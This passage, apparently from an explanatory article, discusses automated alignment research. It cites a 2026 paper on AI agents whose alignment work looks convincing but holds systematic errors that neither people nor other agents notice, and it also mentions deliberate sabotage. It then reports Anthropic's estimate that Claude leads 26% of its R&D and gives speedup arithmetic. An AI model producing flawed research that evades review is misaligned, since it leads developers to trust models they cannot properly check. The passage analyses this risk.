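Much alignment research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could fail at this research even without trying to sabotage it. Their work might look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would then trust a model they should not. The experiments by Chen and colleagues provide little evidence about this danger because the team chose problems where benchmarks would expose most errors.

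### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

Benchmarks test an agent on one small model with one goal. Anthropic instead assessed its own work in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure may share the biases of other language-model judges, and outsiders can't check it. The rise is more informative than the level, provided the models applied the same standard throughout.

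Anthropic's September reports do not attribute any sustained doubling of progress to AI, which is compatible with the 26% figure. If the 26% were a share of working time, Claude did its part instantly, and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly.
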